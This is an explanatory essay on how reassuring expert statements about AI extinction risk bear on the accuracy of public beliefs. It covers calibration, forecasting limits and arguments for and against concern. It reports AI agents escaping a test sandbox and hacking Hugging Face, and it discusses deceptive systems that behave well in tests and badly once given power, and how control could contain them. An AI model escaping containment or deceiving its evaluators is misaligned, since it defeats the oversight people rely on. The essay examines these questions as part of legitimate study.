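# Reassuring expert statements and the accuracy of public beliefs about AI risk

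## What reassuring talk is and what makes a risk belief accurate

Reassuring talk about artificial intelligence (AI) is any public statement by an expert, spoken or written, that a risk from AI is small, distant or under control. It competes for attention with warnings of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Most people who hear either message cannot check the technical arguments behind it. Whether reassuring talk leaves them better informed depends on what belief about the risk would be accurate, which is hard to determine for a disaster that has never happened.

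A case from September 2026 illustrates reassuring talk. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He repeated the warning to a worried-looking Anderson Cooper, the television journalist. Within days, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Marcus (2026) told readers that Cooper "doesn't need to worry about that particular scenario, and that you don't either." He argued that machines are not trying to take over the world and will not be anytime soon, and that they are not yet superintelligent, though they presumably will be eventually. He also argued that nobody had convincingly explained how a hostile superintelligence would go from wanting people gone to killing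 everyone. Marcus added that AI already does real harm and that talk of doom has mostly made the leading companies richer.

Marcus's argument addresses only the scenario in which everyone is dead by 2030. It does not rule out a catastrophe in 2060, or a future in which people survive but are no longer in charge. The argument supports a lower estimate of the risk of extinction by 2030, but it falls well short of showing that AI is safe.

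### Five kinds of reassurance

Marcus mixes several messages, as most speakers do, and they bear on different beliefs.

One reassuring message is that the danger is impossible, though experts seldom put it so flatly. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, comes close in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. Asked whether superintelligence is an absurd concept, Jordan answered "Not absurd" but called it a science-fiction term. He also found no step credible in the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's argument that digital copies of a brain could pool what they learn and so improve exponentially. That is a reason to doubt Hinton's conclusion, but it doesn't prove the conclusion false. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Hinton and now chairs the company AMI Labs, went further at a roundtable in Seoul. 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*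 that LeCun said an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity, because AI advances gradually and in many fields. If he is right, a sudden takeover is impossible, but a slow one could still happen.

Other reassurances place the danger far in the future. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), written for people "freaking out" over talk of doom, LeCun says that current methods will not produce human-level AI "for quite a while" and that AI researchers have long expected it too soon. This lowers the probability of disaster by a near date, but not necessarily the probability that it ever happens.

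Another reassuring message is that today's systems are too weak. In an April 2026 lecture, LeCun said "AI sucks" because systems that handle language well fool people into thinking they are smart, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In Seoul that October, he said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, except in mathematics and software development, it only reproduces what people already know. These statements describe AI in 2026, so a listener who takes comfort from them about 2040 has added a premise. The argument from present limits is the inference that AI will not be dangerous because today's systems fail at certain tasks. Its strength depends on a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of those failures if AI will stay safe divided by their probability if it will not.

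A speaker can also reassure people by accepting that powerful AI will come but promising that people will keep control of it. In June 2023, Fortune (2023) reported, LeCun compared worrying about AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, when nobody had yet invented the turbojets that engineers later made very reliable. He has kept this view since real incidents began. After agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026, he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents are "totally preventable" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to hold the agents, were "leaky and horribly designed." He may be right, but "preventable" describes what competent engineers could do. The risk depends on what companies will do, and in July their precautions fell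 short.

The last message is that other harms matter more. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in a large survey of AI researchers and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024), van Erven calls vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" that draws attention away from more urgent current problems. The science writer Philip Ball takes a related position in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026). Ball says the real counter-argument is about how the industry has framed the debate and has little to do with numbers.

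A simple product shows where each message acts:

$$P(\text{disaster by year } T) = P(\text{dangerous AI by } T) \times P(\text{disaster by } T \mid \text{dangerous AI by } T)$$

"Impossible" sets one of the two factors to zero for every year. "Far off" lowers the left-hand factor, the chance of dangerous AI by year *T*, when *T* is near. "Too weak" means that dangerous AI does not exist today, which leaves the listener to guess about later years. "We will keep control" lowers the right-hand factor, the chance of disaster given such AI. Suppose someone thinks dangerous AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 10% chance of causing disaster if it does. The product is 5%. If a persuasive "far off" talk cuts the 50% to 20%, the product falls to 2%, but the person's estimate for the whole century may not change.

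"Other harms matter more" is a claim about priorities, so it changes neither factor. Someone can put the probability of extinction at 5% and still want regulators to deal with discrimination first, because it is certain and already happening. But speakers do move from claims about priorities to claims about probability. Van Erven also calls the extinction scenarios "baseless speculation", which is a judgement about the evidence and so bears on probability.

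### Calibration and the Brier score

For the claims about probability there is a standard test, provided that the events are ordinary enough. A risk estimate is the probability, or the rating on a scale, that a person gives to a harmful outcome. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the events to which a well-calibrated person gives 10%, about one in ten occurs. The Brier score puts a forecaster's accuracy into one number. For *N* yes-or-no forecasts,

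$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Perfect foresight earns 0, complete certainty in the wrong answer every time earns 1, and saying 50% to everything earns 0.25.

Suppose Ines and Paul each forecast ten harmful events for the coming year, such as an AI agent breaking into a particular bank. Ines gives every event 60% and Paul gives every event 20%. By December, two of the ten have happened. Ines's score is (2 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.32, and Paul's is (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) ÷ 10 = 0.16. Paul is perfectly calibrated, although he couldn't tell which two events would happen. Someone who gave those two 80% and the rest 5% would have scored 0.01.

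Suppose both hear a reassuring talk in January that halves all their estimates and makes them less worried. The table gives their scores for a quiet year with two events and a bad year with six.

| | Estimate for each event | Score if two happen | Score if six happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines without the talk | 60% | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Ines after the talk | 30% | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Paul without the talk | 20% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
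| Paul after the talk | 10% | 0.17 | 0.49 |

In the quiet year, the talk makes Ines's belief more accurate and Paul's slightly less accurate. In the bad year, it makes both beliefs less accurate. Ines and Paul feel calmer in every case, so their calm doesn't show whether the talk improved their accuracy. In the quiet year, Paul now expects half as many events as occur, yet his Brier score worsens by only 0.01. Errors at low probabilities barely affect a Brier score, and many estimates of extinction risk are that low.

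### Why nobody can score an extinction estimate

Human extinction can happen at most once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it did. If it has not happened by 2100, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance will have a squared error of 0.01, and one who gave it a 0.1% chance will have a squared error of 0.000001. Both scores look excellent, and the outcome refutes neither forecast, since an event with a 10% chance fails to occur nine times in ten.

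The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this point in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash because they have a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Extinction by AI has no reference class. Skill at forecasting other events doesn't carry over either, just as a strong record on elections wouldn't make a prediction of an alien landing credible. Even a long record on rare events would not help much. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Each would need to make on the order of a trillion forecasts for their Brier scores to have a 95% chance of revealing the better forecaster, or a hundred million under the logarithmic score, a common alternative. Part of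 the trillion figure comes from letting the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, the Brier calculation gives a little under a hundred thousand, which is still far more than anyone could collect on AI catastrophes.

Narayanan and Kapoor direct this argument at high estimates, which they think are inflated, but it applies equally to low ones. An expert who puts the risk at one in a million also has no track record to support that number.

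So researchers use substitutes. The most natural is accuracy on AI forecasts that have already resolved. In 2022 a tournament collected predictions from 169 people, including specialists and "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting contests. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and specialists 8.6%. Scored as single yes-or-no forecasts, those come to about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. People who expected slow progress were therefore very wrong. Yet the institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about extinction, so the record is no guide to whose long-run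 estimate to trust. Predicting a test result may require different knowledge from predicting whether people can control a machine. Few AI forecasts have resolved so far, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists this among the field's main weaknesses.

Checking whether a person's risk estimates are internally consistent does not require knowing outcomes. Someone's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2050 should not exceed their estimate for 2100, and two wordings of one question should draw the same answer. Often they do not. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question format, roughly the gap between 5% and one in 20 million.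 The graduates gave much lower figures when they first saw example odds of other unlikely events. Many laypeople seem to hold no settled number that a reassuring expert could correct or distort. Consistency is too easy a test of accuracy, though, because a person who answers "zero" to every question passes it.

The remaining measure of accuracy is distance from pooled expert estimates, such as the 2023 survey in which half of the AI researchers put the risk at 5% or more. In the tournament, taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individuals. But a median only cancels errors that point in different directions. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that researchers share an upward bias, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are the ones who go into AI research. The bias could also run the other way, if researchers are reluctant to think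 badly of their own work. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part in the survey and told Scientific American that most respondents were probably not performing a careful risk analysis. Judging accuracy against the pool is also circular, because Jordan and Coxon both count as inaccurate for disagreeing with it, whatever the merits of their arguments.

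### Estimate, worry, policy support and behaviour

Even a good measure of accuracy applies only to risk estimates, and studies of public opinion often measure how worried people feel, what they think governments or companies should do (policy support), or how they behave, such as whether they change a degree course. Risk estimates, worry, policy support and behaviour can each change without the others.

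A survey at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 shows how much the wording of a question matters. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked attendees how probable it is that future AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, with seven answers from "under 5%" to "above 95%". They asked separately how confident people were in that answer, and whether the world should treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, as it does with pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people who completed both surveys agreed that it should, while 43% put the probability below 40%. These results are consistent, since a 10% chance of extinction is reason enough to make it a priority. The probability question sets no deadline, so an attendee could come to believe that the danger is far off without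 changing their answer. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies proceed largely without outside interference, which rules out regulation as a way of keeping control. The survey did not ask about worry or behaviour.

The link between risk estimates and policy views is also loose among professionals. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecast but make different choices because they weigh security against innovation differently. A voter who thinks extinction is nonsense may still want strict AI laws to protect privacy.

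Much of the public argument for reassurance is about worry. LeCun told Axios that a small proportion of high-school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. They could be depressed whether they put the chance of extinction at 2% or 60%. His advice to go to college anyway concerns their behaviour. A student who enrols after hearing it may have revised their estimate or may only feel better, and a survey would have to measure both the estimate and the worry to tell which.

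## Why some experts tell the public that AI risk is overstated

Experts who reassure the public about AI often give reasons that contradict each other. In June 2023, four researchers debated in Toronto whether AI research poses an existential threat. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* lists Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio in favour of the motion, and LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute against it. LeCun accepted that machines would one day surpass people but said that engineers would keep them docile. Mitchell said that AI would stay below human level for a long time. Different evidence would refute each argument, a sudden breakthrough in Mitchell's case and machines repeatedly escaping control in LeCun's.

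The view these experts oppose combines several claims. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), an essay by the philosopher Dan Williams on how to be sceptical responsibly, lists three: within a few years AI will do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. A sceptic can agree with all three about where AI is heading and dispute only how fast. Williams thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the view as the talk of charlatans, because many well-informed people hold it, some with impressive forecasting records.

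### Missing abilities

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport rejects the first two claims outright. The day after Coxon's warning spread, he wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible. He thinks that if one is possible, it is many key inventions away, and that "scaling", or training larger language models on more data and computing power, won't be nearly enough. The companies answer that their models will find the missing inventions by programming better versions of themselves. Newport calls this a "trope" that futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

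In Seoul, as 박 reported, LeCun said that systems that depend on what they learned in training do not understand the physical world well enough. He wants a new kind of AI that takes in its surroundings and predicts what to do next, as people do, so that a robot could manage actions nobody trained it for. If he is right, today's systems fail because they lack this ability, and larger versions of them will fail in the same way.

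The missing ability keeps people safe only if a dangerous system would need it. Such a system may not need to understand the physical world, since an AI agent can break into a company's computers without doing so. The argument also depends on nobody finding the missing ability soon, and LeCun founded AMI Labs to look for it. If he succeeds, he will have to rely on his promise that people will stay in control. The exception he makes for mathematics and software also supports people who expect AI to speed up its own development, since those two skills make up much of AI research. Newport's remark about the age of that idea doesn't show whether it now works.

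*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a related argument from the record of 2023 to 2025. It says that a catastrophe would require sustained self-improvement, independent strategic awareness, and "intractable lethal misalignment", and that nobody had observed any of them. Misalignment means that an AI acts against its developer's intentions. The absence of sustained self-improvement was some evidence of safety, at least for the near term. The absence of lethal misalignment was much weaker evidence. A lethal misalignment that nobody could fix would come close to being the catastrophe itself, so people living in the years before a disaster would not have observed it either.

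The argument that AI lacks important abilities can support a low estimate of the risk over the next few years if its premises hold. It gives much weaker support for a low estimate for 2050, and similar claims about what AI cannot do have often proved wrong later.

### Countermeasures

LeCun's argument that AI can be controlled has more steps than his public remarks suggest. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI into separate premises. LeCun concludes there that catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. One of his arguments starts with the prediction that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate them. The assistant would work like a spam filter, blocking the attack before the person sees it. LeCun adds that countermeasures have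 followed every technological breakthrough, and that advances spread through the industry too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

Spam filters let some messages through, which is tolerable because one bad email rarely ruins anybody. LeCun's comparison therefore holds only if AI failures are survivable, so that engineers can learn from each one. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, disagrees, saying there is no second chance with an existential risk. Koçak and colleagues found that the two men agree on the current state of the technology but disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. Across the podcast's 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic, opponents also rarely disagreed about present facts. Koçak and colleagues did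 not judge who was right, but their result suggests that more examples of AI's current mistakes would change few experts' minds.

The incidents of 2026 partly tested LeCun's argument. He told Forlini that the agents that hacked Hugging Face were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", so he saw no sign of machines having their own aims. But he also said that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. In Seoul he claimed that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. The companies he criticized would have to set those standards themselves or have them imposed.

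### The slow spread of technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case for calm in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. "Normal" does not mean minor here, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Their case depends little on limits to what AI can do. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it was when they wrote, but they argue that new capabilities take decades to change the world.

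"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products from them, and adopting those products, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. Electric generators were common well before they raised measured productivity, which took nearly 40 years from the opening of Thomas Edison's first power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers. Safety precautions also slow progress where errors could cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and retraining, but this took over two decades because each round could be only slightly more ambitious than the last.

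This is also why Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight to exam results. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which rewards recall of legal knowledge. They think the score is very weak evidence of whether a model could practise law, where much of the work has no single correct answer.

Slow adoption alone only postpones a danger, so Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can keep AI under control. In their view, the important thing is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and people can let a system become very capable without giving it much power. Engineers can restrict each system to the access its task requires, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies that take such care to do better in the market. Among self-driving companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had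 to sell its unit. They also expect small failures to expose a badly designed system early. For example, if a robot is told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and steals them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone trusts it with a factory.

The paperclip example works only if the fault shows early. A deceptive system that behaves well in tests and badly once it has power would pass the early stages. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem on which defenders have the advantage, since developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to detect lies. Their reassurance depends heavily on this prediction about research still under way. AI Futures Project's critical reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes their claim that control is enough without alignment, meaning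 without AI whose goals match its developers' intentions. It also disputes their claims about slow adoption and limits on the speed of progress. The case for calm does not need all of these claims, because AI could spread quickly and still be safe if control works. Without working control, slow adoption would only delay the danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, which sounds like "very unlikely", but they use the word for a risk that further research might show to be zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and more measurements settled the matter. The 2% reflected the astronomers' ignorance, and it was a good reason to keep watching until they had better data. Calling misalignment speculative is likewise a reason to research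 it further, and does not show that the risk is low.

They also limit their claims in ways that a listener could miss. They exclude military AI, and they concede that a very large company could do catastrophic damage before it suffered commercially. They describe what they consider the median outcome without giving probabilities, and a median outcome can be mild even if there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

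Five months later, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, denied that their message was "nothing to see here, move along". They repeated their main claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and said this would stay true even if AI began to improve itself. As evidence that knowing what AI can do is not enough to predict its social effects, they cite a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. His predictions for the technology up to 2026 were very accurate, but he got the social effects mostly wrong, as he has acknowledged. The mass manipulation of elections that many people predicted had not happened, while delusions linked to flattering chatbots surprised most observers. Such errors are a good reason to distrust detailed forecasts of disaster, but a disaster that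 nobody forecast could still happen.

The hack of Hugging Face is some evidence against their central premise. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and did harm during development, before any customer had used them. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it shows that withholding a system from users does not always prevent it from harming other people.

### Probabilities without a basis

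People who express the fears these experts want to calm often cite a number, usually the 5% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The organisers invited about 20,000 people, including Dietterich, and 2,778 took part. Dietterich objected to the questions, telling Scientific American that many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task. Not every AI researcher accepts that assumption, and Dietterich thinks almost any answer given under it could be used to support an alarming conclusion.

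To get an overall risk, the respondent would still have to multiply such an answer by the chance that anyone builds the machine. This greatly lowers the estimate for someone who doubts that the machine will be built, but hardly changes it for someone who expects it within ten years.

Dietterich also objected that nobody asked the respondents to back up their predictions. He would rather see funding for research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit. Van Erven complained that the extinction questions did not specify a mechanism, a date or what the AI could do. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential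 risk a concern, and that the question deserves at least one survey. Her reply is sound on that point, because the survey is evidence of what researchers believe. Dietterich's complaint applies most strongly to headlines that present those beliefs as a measurement of the danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI catastrophe has no reference class, and that nobody has an exact model of it like the one that gives the odds in poker. They therefore reject policies that depend on multiplying an estimated chance of extinction by the harm it would cause. They still think governments should act, and they favour early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and other measures that would help whichever side is right about the risk.

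In Toronto, Yann LeCun compared the risk from AI to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, and Melanie Mitchell called it negligible. Astronomers can estimate asteroid risk by counting craters and tracking orbits, but nobody has comparable data on AI to support these low estimates. Experts can consistently say that nobody can put a number on the risk, but if they conclude that people shouldn't worry, they are implicitly estimating that it is low.

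Marcus has a better argument for discounting the insiders' numbers, based on the limits of their expertise. He accepts Coxon's account of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly confirmed that account and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. But Marcus sees little reason to think that such people understand how the world works outside their technical field, and says they know nothing about war. This is a fair reason to give the 10% estimate less weight, though most of the scientists who reassure the public have no expertise in war either.

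### Who gains from fear

Some experts argue that the public is afraid because of the stories it hears. LeCun calls an AI takeover science fiction, and many people first encountered the idea in films about killer robots. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) argues that talk of superintelligent beings escaping human oversight distorts how people understand computer systems and misdirects their concern. He thinks utopian promises are just as misleading. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) writes that "fear sells" because it is the simplest story, and that some of the most extreme views of the risk reached the public.

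Researchers had warned about AI for years with little public effect. Lambert thinks news of Coxon's resignation spread because the Hugging Face hack and an AI solution to a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow had already made people pay attention. If he is right, the fear of September 2026 was partly a response to evidence.

A fear that came entirely from films could still be justified. Someone who fears flying because of disaster movies can look up the crash rate and find that the fear is exaggerated. There is no comparable statistic for AI risk. If the public's fear of AI comes from films and headlines, that is a reason to distrust its estimate of the risk, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

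A stronger version of this argument accuses the companies of spreading the fear. In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* argued that talk of AI destroying humanity serves technology companies' agenda and hinders regulation of the harms AI already causes. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that promises of paradise and warnings of doom are both hype that makes the product sound more powerful than it is. O'Sullivan (2025) adds in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology leaders present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Marcus claims that whenever people "scream that AI is going to kill us all", investors put in billions more.

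LeCun also wants the warnings to stop, but he thinks they have the opposite effect. He told Forlini that company bosses who say AI could kill everyone are running "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Warnings might attract investors and also repel the public. Marcus doesn't show that they bring in money, because he doesn't separate their effect from that of better products, which also attract investment. He also thinks at least some of the companies believe what they say, which fits badly with the idea of a deliberate sales trick.

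The claim that alarm draws attention away from present harms assumes that people who worry more about extinction will worry less about discrimination or surveillance, and survey experiments have not found that trade-off. Even if the critics are right about both the distraction and the companies' financial motives, neither point makes catastrophe less likely. A company that sells flood barriers profits when people fear floods, but its profits don't change the chance of a flood. Its customers should still check its forecasts against someone else's, and the critics have likewise given good reasons to discount AI companies' testimony and to regulate present harms.

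### Officials and companies that play the danger down

People who reassure the public also have interests, and their statements should be discounted in the same way. Sinha reports that President Trump said at the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. The remark presents losing the race as the danger and gives no reason to think that winning it would be safe. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, called the Hugging Face hack the "responsibility of OpenAI management", and Forlini counts him and LeCun among those who believe such incidents are preventable. A government that wants its companies to lead has a motive to blame managers before it blames the technology. Bessent may still be right, and a technical investigation of how the agents got out could test his claim, whatever his motives.

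LeCun has a commercial interest in this debate. His new firm, AMI Labs, stands to gain if investors decide that language models are a dead end, and a general slowdown in AI development could hurt it. But his opinion predates the firm. He made much the same arguments in 2023, when he worked for Meta, which was building language models itself. He has also questioned other people's motives, telling Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push" and naming effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has long campaigned on the dangers of AI, as the source. Funders linked to that movement also supported the organisation behind the survey that Dietterich declined. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than people think. Readers can check her questions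 for bias and compare LeCun's claims about language models with what the models go on to do.

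## Why others object, and what they would have experts say instead

Critics of reassuring talk think experts can be wrong to tell the public to relax even when they have no commercial motive and are right about today's systems. Some think a possible catastrophe is too serious to dismiss without being nearly certain that it won't happen. Others, who advise health agencies on what to say in emergencies, object mainly to overconfidence and want experts to say how unsure they are.

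### The bigger the disaster, the lower the bar

*Nature*'s June 2023 editorial contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk with serious discussion of actual risks. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) called that kind of dismissal "little short of reckless". He objects that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to justify the certainty its dismissal required. He takes no side on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

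Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms because sending home someone who is having a heart attack is much worse than admitting a healthy person. Criminal courts require the prosecution to prove its case because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. In both cases, the difference in harm justifies an unequal burden of proof. Wrongly dismissing an existential risk could lead to eight billion deaths, so Price concludes that people who want to set the risk aside must prove far more than people who want it examined.

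Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price uses this rate as a rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. An expert who is 99% sure that AI won't cause extinction leaves a 1% risk, which is 100,000 times that limit. Even an expert with a good argument that the risk is one in a billion might not meet it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a mistake, and that the risk is 1% if it does. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, or 1,000 times the limit. The comparison is loose, though, because a flight is a repeated event and Price doesn't say whether its equivalent is one AI model, a year or a century.

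His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Cold had damaged the seals in its booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the rockets, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier. The day before the launch, with frost forecast, he and his colleagues spent hours arguing for a delay. Their managers agreed at first, but overruled them after NASA officials objected. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman found that the engineers he asked put the risk at about 1 in 100.

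Price admits AI is a harder case. Boisjoly's team had designed the system whose failure they predicted, whereas leading AI scientists disagree about a machine nobody has built yet. NASA also had people whose job was to weigh the warning. Price saw no equivalent for AI in 2024, so he thinks the responsibility falls on journals and prominent scientists.

If tiny probabilities of huge disasters count, the principle seems to forbid almost everything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth handing over a wallet. Price replies that people should consider who is raising the concern, which would rule out the mugger. He adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities experts claim are "very far from tiny".

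That second reply relies on the kind of expert estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor consider baseless. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that experts share the same cognitive biases, so counting them is a poor substitute for evidence, and that people should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence. Price answers that decision-makers usually have to work with rough and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. He is right that weak evidence doesn't make a risk small. But he doesn't say how many worried experts it takes for a risk to meet the threshold, so his first reply cannot settle a dispute with experts on both sides.

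The principle is also about what people may ignore and leaves open what they should believe. A scientist who puts the risk at 0.1% and calls for more research complies with it. Marcus violates it when he tells Anderson Cooper that he needn't worry, unless Marcus is almost certain. How much to do about a risk also depends on the downsides of acting. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, see possible distraction from present harms as one of them. Price sees no need to choose between present and future risks, since regulators have to handle both and today's decisions may limit what people can do later.

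### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the best-known scientists to warn about AI, often uses the example of Ernest Rutherford to show how quickly a leading expert's dismissal can be proved wrong. In September 1933 Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, the physicist Leo Szilard had read about the speech in a newspaper and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which later made reactors and bombs possible.

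Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has argued for decades that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, explains how such errors happen in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argues that people who know how hard the work is with today's tools tend to forget that their successors will have better ones. In 1933, for example, physicists had to split atoms by laboriously bombarding them with other particles. He adds that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before the brothers flew, and that Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one.

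The best answer is that these cases are hand-picked. People remember them because the experts were wrong, and few remember the many dismissals that proved right, such as physicists' rejection of cold fusion in 1989. Three anecdotes can't show how often confident dismissals turn out wrong, which would require collecting them all. They do show that even the most knowledgeable person alive can wrongly dismiss something, which matters if the bar is as low as Price says.

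Yudkowsky concedes that people also called powered flight decades away when it really was. He claims only that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same to the person thinking it whether the technology is fifty years away or two. If so, an expert's "decades away" is still evidence, but weak evidence. Suppose experts say "decades away" 90% of the time when a technology is more than ten years off, and 60% of the time when it is closer. A listener who started at even odds should, after hearing it, be only 60% confident that the technology is more than ten years off.

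Rutherford's mistake doesn't show that danger was imminent. Szilard had no element that would sustain his chain reaction until other scientists discovered uranium fission at the end of 1938. Anyone who heard about his idea in 1933 and expected an atomic bomb by 1936 would have been wrong too.

### Smoke without a fire alarm

Yudkowsky's larger argument is that there will never be clear enough signs that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close. AGI is AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks, and many who think it is far off propose to start worrying when such signs appear.

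Yudkowsky's title comes from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but one sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time. He thinks the students feared looking foolish more than they doubted the smoke. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, and he can't recall one that went off because of a real fire. But everyone hears it and knows everyone else does, so people can leave without embarrassment.

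He argues that, with AI, someone can always explain a sign away. When a program won at the board game Go, sceptics could say that Go was easier than people had thought. He also complains that leading scientists would believe AGI was near only when they could see how to build it, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when machines impressed them in conversation. By then, he says, it would be too late to start preparing.

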